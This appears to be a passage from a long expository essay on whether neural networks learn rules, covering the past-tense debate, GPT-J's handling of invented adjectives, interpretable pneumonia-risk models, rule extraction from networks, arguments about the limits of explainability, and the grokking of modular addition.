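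Pinker and Prince also objected that the network cannot learn many rules that human languages have, but can learn rules that no human language has. For example, it could easily learn to say every word backwards, because each sound triple would need only a connection to its mirror image. A theory of how children learn language should help explain why no language forms its past tense that way. Some of the network's successes, such as learning different groups of irregular verbs in a similar order to children, are not evidence for it over rule-based theories, which predict them equally well.

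Some of these faults are specific to this network. One that also received a verb's meaning could tell the two kinds of "ring" apart. The larger dispute was about whether networks implement rules or replace them. A network might run a rule as a computer's circuits run a program, in which case the rule is an exact description at a higher level. Or the network might work without the rule, which would then be only a rough summary of its behaviour. Pinker and Prince called this more radical view "eliminative connectionism" and attributed it to Rumelhart and McClelland, whose own wording was a little more careful. Rumelhart and McClelland said their network could be seen as one large rule or as a store of memorised pairs, but that neither description was quite right, because similar verbs blend together in the same weights.

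Pinker and Prince later defended a compromise, which psychologists call a dual-mechanism theory. On this view, a rule produces "walked", while "sang" comes from memory. People can also form new past tenses by analogy with ones they remember, which would explain why many people accept "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling".

### An intuitive processor below the level of symbols

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) gave a general account of what such networks contribute to psychology. He distinguished two kinds of mental work. A "conscious rule interpreter" follows instructions stated in words, as when a beginner in French works through a table of verb endings. An "intuitive processor" handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and experts' hunches. These abilities are roughly what Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

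Smolensky argued that fluent speakers rely on an intuitive processor that works below the level of symbols, rather than applying the beginner's rules faster or unconsciously. This processor works on the activity of many units, and a concept such as "coffee" is a pattern across them. Each connection is a soft constraint, meaning that if one unit is on, another should probably be on too. The network settles into a state that satisfies as many of these constraints as it can. In one of Smolensky's examples, a network answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. When the problem was consistent and the network had enough time, its answers obeyed Ohm's law, though no part of the network stated the law. It still produced a reasonable best fit when the problem was inconsistent. Smolensky therefore regarded symbolic rules as approximations of the underlying process, much as Newton's mechanics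 approximates quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), that thought has a structure this picture leaves out. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". People don't learn these sentences one by one, the way a tourist learns a phrasebook. If thoughts are built from symbols, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But a network could have unrelated units for the two thoughts, and its training might supply only one of them. They accepted that a network could be built to operate on structured symbols, but argued that psychologists would then still explain thinking by the symbols, and the network would only be the hardware that runs them.

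Smolensky replied that patterns of activity can have parts too, though the parts are approximate and vary with context. Today's language models easily handle both sentences about John, so networks can learn to do this. This doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted a theory in which a mind could not have one ability without the other. It also doesn't explain what happens inside a trained network when it behaves as though it had a rule.

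### Invented adjectives

Regular verbs are poor evidence of whether people learn word endings as rules or by analogy. Given the unfamiliar verb "rick", a speaker who applies the rule "add -ed" and one who copies the most similar known verbs will both say "ricked". A test needs cases in which the two methods lead to different forms. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, found such cases among English nouns formed from adjectives.

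Some adjectives form nouns with a predictable ending. Those ending in -able nearly always take -ity, as in "availability", and those in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less predictable, and English has both "sensitivity" and "aggressiveness". The researchers studied GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, because its training text is public, so they could count every relevant word in it. They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the text. They recorded to which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability, using 12 differently worded requests.

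They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler programs, which learned from the adjectives and nouns in the same text. The rule program finds what pairs of words have in common and merges these patterns into increasingly general rules, each with a score for reliability. It then applies the most reliable matching rule to a new adjective. The analogy program stores all the examples without forming rules. It adds up the new adjective's similarity to every stored adjective that takes -ity, does the same for -ness, and chooses the ending with the larger total.

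Each program came in two versions, one that counted every word once and one that counted every occurrence. The two versions can choose different endings for the same adjective. For example, a new adjective might be equally similar to four stored adjectives. Three take -ity, and their nouns occur ten times each. The fourth takes -ness, and its noun occurs 100 times. Counting each word once favors -ity by three to one, but counting occurrences favors -ness by 100 to 30.

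Given the invented adjective "pepulative", both versions of the rule program chose -ity because their most reliable matching rule adds -ity to adjectives ending in -tive. The analogy program also chose -ity when it counted each word once, since 88 of the nouns formed from known -lative adjectives end in -ity and 27 end in -ness. When it counted every occurrence, it chose "pepulativeness" because "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

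The table gives the share of invented adjectives on which each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Analogy, counting words | Analogy, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

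For the predictable endings, all four versions made identical choices, so these words can't help decide between rules and analogy. For -ous, the analogy program that counted occurrences clearly matched GPT-J best. It also came first for -ive, but its lead over the rule program that counted occurrences was not statistically significant. Even the best match is modest, since tossing a coin would agree with GPT-J about half the time. The result is evidence against one well-developed rule program, and a different set of rules might do better.

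These results could also fit a dual-mechanism theory, in which GPT-J uses analogy for the unpredictable endings and a rule for the regular ones. Hofmann and colleagues tested this possibility with real words. A rule treats all the words it covers alike, so if GPT-J makes "selfishness" by rule, it should be no more certain of that noun than of a rare one in the same class. The researchers took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the training text, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. In all ten classes of adjective they examined, the preference was stronger for nouns that appear more than 100 times than for those that appear ten times or fewer. The effect was smallest in the most regular classes and grew as the competition between -ity and -ness increased. Analogy predicts this, because when similar adjectives take different endings,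 the choice depends more on the memory of the word's own noun.

In Ravindran's interview *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert*, the study's senior author draws the broad conclusion that language models use analogical reasoning and "do not use rules". The frequency test supports this only if we assume that a system with a rule does not also store the rule's results. A network that applied a rule and also memorized common words would be more confident about those words as well. The evidence against a pure rule system in GPT-J is therefore strong, but it is weaker against a system that also memorizes some of the words its rules cover.

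### How people differ

Twenty-two native English speakers also chose nouns for the invented adjectives. Their choices were closest to the analogy program that counted each word once, which agreed with the majority on 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues explain in the 2024 preprint that they had to ask GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, because its developer did not provide the probabilities. People therefore seem to use analogy too, but they seem to consider how many different words follow a pattern. Both language models gave too much weight to how often particular words occur.

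People also find a rare word more familiar if they know its parts. Few have seen "precancellation", but most recognise "pre-", "cancel" and "-ation". When Hofmann and colleagues compared about 2,800 rare words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others. GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency in its training text. Pierrehumbert takes this to mean that language models have nothing like a person's mental dictionary. This may not hold for current models, as GPT-J dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023.

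### Three simple statistics

If word frequency has so much influence on which noun a model prefers, it may also account for much of what a model does with ordinary text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on 1,418 saved copies of language models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and used three different designs. For tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences from the web, the researchers recorded the probability each copy gave to the word that actually came next. They then tried to predict these probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, from three numbers:

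- how common the word is overall
- how likely it is after the four words before it, judging by counts of five-word sequences in a large body of text
- how close its meaning is to the meanings of the earlier words in the sentence

A weighted sum of the three explained the most variation between words early in training, when a model has learned little more than which words are common. At its peak, it explained between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The fit fell as training went on, with overall frequency mattering less and the preceding words mattering more. After the first few steps of training, the sum always explained at least half of the variation, even in the largest models.

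A good fit of this kind is compatible with rules, since a person with perfect grammar would also expect common words more often than rare ones, and would expect "tower" after "the top of the Eiffel". The fit also doesn't show that the models calculate these three quantities, because Michaelov and colleagues compared only inputs and outputs. Researchers have found the shortcuts that some networks use for arithmetic by looking inside them. The part that the statistics fail to explain may be the most informative result. It grew most in the largest models, during the period when they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests, which suggests that they had started to use more complex cues.

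### Can a network hold a rule tacitly?

All these comparisons are about which description best fits a network's outputs. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) asked what would have to be true inside a network for it to know a rule without containing a statement of that rule. He gave three conditions, which Budding explains with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

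Davies's condition of semantic description requires inputs and outputs to mean something, as sentences and city names do. The central condition, causal systematicity, requires one internal mechanism to produce all the answers that follow a common pattern. Answers to sentences about the Eiffel Tower follow such a pattern because they all depend on the fact that it is in Paris. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would use a separate process for each and would not know the fact in Davies's sense. The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower to share some physical property inside the network, such as a particular pattern of activation, that triggers the common mechanism. This kind of syntax has little to do with grammar.

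Davies thought that networks of the kind Smolensky described would fail this last condition. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern is present every time coffee is represented, the same mechanism may not respond each time. Without the shared property, the network also lacks causal systematicity, and so has no tacit knowledge of the rule.

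Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. A language model first turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough for a shared mechanism to process related inputs, and proposes it as a weaker version of Davies's condition.

The main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. To find where the model stored the fact, they first scrambled its activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time until it did. This pointed to units in the middle layers. Changing an association there usually changed the model's answers to rewordings of the sentence, as causal systematicity requires, and left unrelated facts alone.

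Both results were good but imperfect. Budding also reports that Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the search had located the fact. The mechanism may therefore be spread over several layers, or the search may not identify it reliably. Knowing the location of one tower is also much narrower than knowing a rule that applies to any adjective ending in -ish.

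Budding's weaker condition also brings tacit rules closer to analogy. If similar inputs reach a shared mechanism because they lie near one another, the network relies on similarity, as the analogy program does. The two accounts still predict different results if researchers change the network. Suppose they found a component in GPT-J that was active for every -ish adjective, and suppressed it. If the component carries a tacit rule, GPT-J should lose its preference for -ness with all of these adjectives, including "selfish", "foolish" and the invented "friquish", but keep its preference with adjectives in -ous. If GPT-J works by analogy, weakening its memory of a single word, "manipulativeness", would be more informative. GPT-J should then shift towards -ity for "pepulative", shift less for neighbouring adjectives that are less similar, and hardly change for distant ones.

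## Pneumonia risk: the same data as readable rules and as a network

A hospital that relies on a neural network needs to know what the network has learned, because its mistakes can harm patients. In the mid-1990s, a large American project that included researchers in Pittsburgh compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. With good predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks predicted best, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because of a rule that another program had learned from the project's records.

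*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports each method's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as the lender's neuron does, scored 0.77. On a second set, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

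The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but doctors could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

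As an invented example, suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Among those who also have asthma, 5% die if they are treated in intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. Almost all the asthma patients in the records were treated in intensive care, so a program that learns from the records will predict that asthma patients have a lower than average risk of dying. If the hospital therefore sends them home, their death rate will rise from 5% to 20%.

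The researchers could easily delete the rule. They assumed the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Since nobody could read the networks to check, the project used logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which the researchers could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

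### A model that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a generalized additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

Logistic regression has the same form, but it can only use a straight line for each input. The new model had 46 inputs and also included terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, such as age and cancer. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the total score into a probability. A patient with a score of −2.2 has a 10% risk of dying. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, which raises the risk to 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 30% or more.

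In this model, anyone can see from the asthma graph that asthma lowers the score. A doctor can delete the graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score, without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also revealed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records contained no heart rates in this range. Staff had apparently entered all of them as 0, for "normal".

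The model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

A doctor who can read the model still has to work out what causes what. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model's graphs show correlations and would change if someone added or removed an input and retrained the model. If the hospital removed asthma, part of the misleading pattern might reappear in the graph for an input that often accompanies it, such as wheezing.

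A model's size also limits how much of it anyone can read. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to study. But usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and the program can list them in order of importance. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top terms were mostly about earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous 12 months.

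### Rudin's case for readable models

Caruana (2017) asked an audience whether a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on data from a million patients, would be safe to use. He answered that an expert must first be able to understand and edit it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly urged people, in the title of a 2019 paper, to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her research includes rule-based systems for prison sentencing and medical diagnosis.

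Rudin mainly objects to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after a model has made its decision. Rudin told Nautilus that many explanations may fit what a complex model does, and asked whether people will just pick the one they want to be correct. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the model itself. For example, the asthma graph is the part of the additive model that lowers the score.

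The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Nautilus also describes an IBM researcher, Dmitry Malioutov, who built a network for a large insurance company and offered the company a set of rules as an alternative. The company chose the rules even though they were less accurate and every percentage point mattered to it. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton defends the opposite choice for very large datasets. He argues that a model can learn from more inputs than any person could consciously consider, and that requiring it to be readable may hold it back.

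The pneumonia results support both sides to some extent. On the first set of records, choosing logistic regression lowered the project's AUC by 0.09, a large loss. The additive model apparently avoided any such loss on the second set, but nobody has reported its AUC on the first.

These comparisons also unfairly favour the unreadable models. Researchers measure accuracy on records from the same hospitals, where asthma patients did die less often. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the measured accuracy while making the model safer for patients.

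Rudin's case is strongest where each input means something on its own, as age and temperature do. In a photograph, the inputs are thousands of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how the brightness of one pixel affects the result. People who want rules for such tasks have to extract them from a network.

### One branch for every pattern

In one sense, a network can always be written as explicit rules, at least if it is a ReLU network, whose units replace negative scores with zero. For any input, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes on its score unchanged. Once we know which units are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so a single weighted sum gives the output for every input that turns on the same units.

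Suppose the lender adds a second unit to the neuron from the first section. Unit A is the original neuron, with income still in tens of thousands, and unit B computes missed payments − 1. After negative values have become zero, the network calculates A − 2B and approves the loan if the result is above 0. This network is equivalent to a decision tree with four branches:

| Unit A | Unit B | Result | Decision |
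|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Refuse |
| Off | On | 2 − 2 × missed payments | Refuse |
| On | Off | 1.5 × income − 2 × missed payments − 3 | Approve |
| On | On | 1.5 × income − 4 × missed payments − 1 | Approve if above 0 |

The tree reproduces every decision of the network. An applicant with two missed payments, for example, needs an income above 60,000. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree exists for every ReLU network in which signals travel only forwards. Most language models use smoother units and multiply activations together, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

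Each extra unit can split every existing branch in two, so n units produce up to 2^n branches. For 100 units, that is up to about 1.27 × 10^30 branches. A computer that checked a billion branches a second would need about 40 trillion years to check that many.

Many of these branches may be impossible to reach. If the lender's network had 100 units in a single layer but still only two inputs, each unit would correspond to one straight line on a chart of income against missed payments. A hundred lines divide a chart into at most 5,051 areas, so at most 5,051 branches could apply. This maximum rises steeply with more inputs.

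*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that converts a neural network into a decision tree. It builds only the branches that the training examples use, and adds others if new inputs need them. From tests on smaller networks, Monke, Fresz and colleagues estimate that it could convert a network with 10,000 units in 3 to 30 minutes. An earlier program that built every branch would need about 10^49 years.

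The resulting tree is still hard to read. Each question in an ordinary decision tree is about one thing, such as whether the patient is over 65. In a tree made from a network, every question can involve all the inputs. For the pneumonia records, a single question would be whether a weighted sum of 46 measurements is above zero, and a network with 48 units would lead to 48 such questions about each patient. Monke and colleagues accept that the readability of these trees "remains theoretical in nature" unless someone simplifies them further.

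Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the equivalence in the other direction, to train trees. They show that M units can represent a tree with 2^M end points, because the branches share weights. If the lender changes the number 1.5 in unit A, the formulas change in both of the branches where A is on. Writing out the tree therefore adds no information beyond the weights, and it hides the fact that the branches share them.

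### Training a short list of rules to copy a network

Rule extraction usually aims for something shorter, a list of rules that gives nearly the same answers as the network. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, produce such lists by a process modelled on evolution:

1. They train a network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, on medical records.
2. A program creates 100 sets of if-then rules. Each rule combines conditions, such as one measurement being above a certain value, and votes for a diagnosis. If no rule applies, a default diagnosis does.
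3. The program scores each set by how often it agrees with the network, and also by how few conditions it contains.
4. It combines and randomly alters the better sets, then repeats the process for 200 generations.

The researchers trained each network only on typical patients, which in the test below means the middle 80% of the data. They then tested the networks and the rules on other typical patients and on patients with unusual measurements. The table shows how often each matched the recorded diagnosis, averaged over ten runs.

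| Condition | Average number of conditions in the rules | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Unusual patients: network | Unusual patients: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% |

These rule sets are very short. When the program rewarded only agreement with the network, the rule sets for the same three tests averaged between 39 and 132 conditions and were not consistently more accurate. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that short rules capture general principles rather than noise in the records. This is a good result for a clinic that wants a simple and fairly reliable test.

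The rules are less impressive as explanations of the networks. On unusual breast cancer cases, the rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%, so they must have given different answers in at least 16.6% of these cases. If a doctor consulted the rules to find out why the network had misjudged an unusual patient, the rules would often explain a different answer from the one the network gave.

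The rules also depend on which inputs the program uses to compare them with the network. In another test, Kodavanti and colleagues treated the original records as lost and matched the rules to the network's answers for randomly generated patients. On typical heart patients, the accuracy of rules evolved only to agree with the network fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. The researchers think accuracy fell because the rules now also copied the network's poor guesses about kinds of patients it had never seen.

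Even if the rules and the network agreed in every case, the rules might only fit the network, in Quine's sense, without describing what guides it to its answers. Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about pictures. When asked whether a window had drapes, it first looked at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. A rule about windows could give the same answers as a rule about beds for most photographs of bedrooms, but only the rule about beds would describe what the network was doing.

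Another approach is to build a network out of logical operations from the start. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) use units that stand for AND and OR. The weight on an input to an AND unit represents the probability that the input is necessary, and a negative weight means that its absence is necessary. They trained such a network on finished games of noughts and crosses, labelled only by whether X had won. The network recovered the winning rules exactly, and because it consists of those rules, they also describe how it works.

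Ordinary networks don't stay readable this way, even if they begin with rules. Perreault and colleagues mention a 1994 method that wrote experts' rules into a standard network before training. The network could use the rules, but nobody could extract them after training because the knowledge had spread across many weights.

### Are the valuable abilities the ones nobody can explain?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that difficulties like these are unavoidable. The argument is about large language models and takes the form of a proof by contradiction:

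1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does with every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

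Cheng concludes that rules cannot capture a model's valuable abilities. If they could, expert systems would already have those abilities, and nobody would need language models.

The fourth premise rests on the history of artificial intelligence. Expert systems dominated the field in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down their knowledge as if-then statements. These systems worked in some narrow areas but failed as a general method. Cheng attributes this failure to tacit knowledge, since the engineers could record only what the specialists could put into words.

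This explanation makes the step from the third premise to the fourth doubtful. In the third, "expert system" means any set of readable rules, wherever it came from, but the evidence for the fourth concerns rules that people wrote by hand after interviews. The Pittsburgh program instead learned its rules from records, including one that no doctor would have given an interviewer, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The failure of hand-written systems is therefore weak evidence about what programs that learn their rules can find.

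If we ignore readability, the fourth premise is false. The tree for a ReLU network is a set of rules exactly as capable as the network. Rules could also match a language model that always chooses its most probable next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens, and a list with one rule for each would match the model on all of them, though it would be too long for anyone to use.

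The argument therefore depends entirely on the word "readable". It needs evidence that no set of rules short enough for people to understand could match a language model, even one that a computer finds by examining the model. This may well be true of the model as a whole, but it doesn't follow from what happened in the 1980s.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. A model that can't be fully explained as a whole may still have many valuable abilities that can each be explained. With the additive model, readable graphs were enough to do what the pneumonia networks did well, at least on one set of records.

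Cheng rejects the suggestion that better tools might find the missing rules, arguing that separate if-then rules, however many there are, cannot in principle capture variables that are so tightly coupled. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones, the force applied, the wear on the blade and several other things. The best value of each depends on all the others, and they change together as the knife moves. The argument draws on Smolensky's account of networks that satisfy many soft constraints at once.

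But rules can describe variables that depend on one another. In the lender's two-unit network, an increase in income matters only if unit A is on, which depends on missed payments, and the four-branch table represents this exactly. Equations can describe more than such rules can. Every planet pulls on every other, and physicists describe their joint motion with a few lines of mathematics. That description is explicit even though it isn't a list of if-then rules, so the second premise defines explanation too narrowly.

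Smooth changes are difficult for if-then rules because they require so many rules. Cheng names seven variables for the butcher. A manual that divided each into ten ranges and gave an instruction for every combination would need ten million instructions. With 20 ranges each, it would be more precise but need 1.28 billion. Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could describe the skill "in theory", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the obstacle is one of principle.

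Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem would prevent a language model from explaining itself. The theorem shows that certain formal systems cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own code.

It remains reasonable to claim that, in practice, an ability that depends on many interacting variables may involve too many rules for anyone to read. Cheng still thinks it is worth studying the insides of networks to find dangerous blind spots, but would rely on restricting a model's permissions to keep it safe.

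### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a more modest result that does hold in principle. Any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must differ from that model on at least one input. Rao treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. He measures the simplicity of each function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it.

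The proof is short. Suppose an explanation agreed with the model on every input. The program for the explanation would then also be a program for the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation. (The theorem needs the word "significantly" because the length of a program depends slightly on the programming language.)

We can't tell from the theorem how often the explanation will be wrong. It might fail only on a strange input that never occurs, or it might fail on one breast cancer patient in six. The theorem also doesn't imply that large networks are complex. A far smaller network generated all the weights of the digit reader at Cold Spring Harbor, so a fairly short program can reproduce the digit reader's behaviour. The tree with 2^100 branches is also less complex than it looks, because a program can work out any branch from the weights of 100 units.

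Some functions have no short explanation. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a lender could assign "approve" or "refuse" to them in 2^1,024 different ways. Fewer than 2^101 programs are 100 bits long or shorter, so almost all of these lending policies have no description that short, and the only way to explain one of them is to list most of its decisions. Trained networks are unlikely to be so patternless, since they learn from regularities in data, but those regularities may not be simple.

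Rao's definition applies to explanations of everything a model does. An explanation of one decision, or of a group of similar ones, can be much simpler and still correct. For applicants with at most one missed payment, the lender's two-unit network makes the same decisions as the original neuron, and the lender can explain those decisions without unit B.

Rao shows that, for functions that change gradually, the necessary complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but much more slowly with the accuracy required. In the butcher's manual, for example, each new variable multiplies the length by ten or more. Rao concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also require explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error.

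### Is it a mistake to look for rules?

The philosopher Rémy Demichelis thinks the search for a network's rules is misguided even where size is no obstacle. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of how words get their meaning. If someone points at a pencil and says "tove", the word could mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard. A learner finds out which by seeing how people use the word in different situations. A written definition would not settle the matter, because the learner would have to interpret it, and any rule for interpreting it would also need to be interpreted.

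Demichelis argues that networks learn words in a similar way, from examples people show them, and sometimes pick up the wrong meaning. One image network had seen wolves only in snow, so it mistook snowy landscapes for pictures of wolves. If people don't follow a complete set of rules when they use the word "cat", it makes little sense to ask for the rules a network follows when it applies the word. Demichelis still wants researchers to interpret networks as well as they can, because some networks discriminate against people, but expects only partial interpretations.

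The argument also implies that people can understand seemingly clear rules only if they already share a good deal of unwritten knowledge. The lender's written instruction is to refuse certain applicants who have "missed a payment", but it doesn't specify whether a payment that arrives one day late counts. Staff at the lender know the answer from practice.

But Wittgenstein's point concerns what makes the use of a word correct, whereas people who examine a network often want to know what caused its output. A network can multiply and add without interpreting a rule, so this inquiry doesn't run into an endless series of interpretations. With the network that associated wolves with snow, researchers can test whether snow affects the answer by removing it from a picture, and they don't need a complete definition of "wolf" to do so.

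Researchers could have run the same kind of test on the pneumonia networks by changing "asthma" from yes to no for one patient, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the two predictions. Testing each of the 46 inputs separately would have been easy, but testing every pair would have taken 1,035 comparisons per patient, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to try. To choose which combinations to test, researchers need some idea of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

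## Addition: what was found inside networks that learned to add

Addition is a good task for studying how a network computes its answer. People know several exact methods for it, so researchers can check whether a network has learned one of them. They began with very small networks that could do only one kind of sum.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Their version used the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The network was a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It became nearly perfect on the other 70%, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

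### Numbers as angles

The network's method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30° further round than the last, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is one o'clock.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 10 they are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the total:

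cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°. To turn it into an answer, the network gives every number on the clock a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that number and the point. One o'clock scores 1, the highest possible value. Twelve and two score 0.87, and seven, on the opposite side, scores −1.

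With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart. The numbers one above and one below the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could make one of them score highest. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Going from 0 to 1 means moving 14 places round one circle, and 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the numbers one above and one below it each score about −2.

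Nobody programmed the network to use sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues found them by examining the trained weights, then checked how well the formula described the network's outputs. The network produces 113 scores for each pair of numbers, more than 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of five waves, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores.

The researchers also altered the network's computation to check that the formula did more than fit the outputs. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores made the network's predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five waves improved the predictions and reduced the measure of error that training minimises by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's main processing layer, 433 each responded mostly to a single wave. Replacing the activations of all 433 with values from fitted trigonometric formulas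 left the accuracy unchanged.

This is very good evidence that the formula describes the cause of the network's answers. The network also comes close to meeting Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule, because one mechanism produces the answers to all the sums, and people can write the rule in a few lines.

### From a list of answers to a formula

Before it learned this method, the network spent its first 1,400 passes through the training examples memorising them. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most others. Thousands of passes later, its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and from outside it looks like sudden insight.

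Since Nanda and colleagues knew which five waves the finished network used, they could measure how much it had depended on them at each earlier point:

1. Up to pass 1,400, the network made no use of these waves.
2. From pass 1,400 to 9,400, removing the waves did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs. The network was moving from memorised answers to the formula, but its results on new pairs hardly changed.
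3. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, the remaining memorised answers faded, and only then did its results on new pairs improve sharply.

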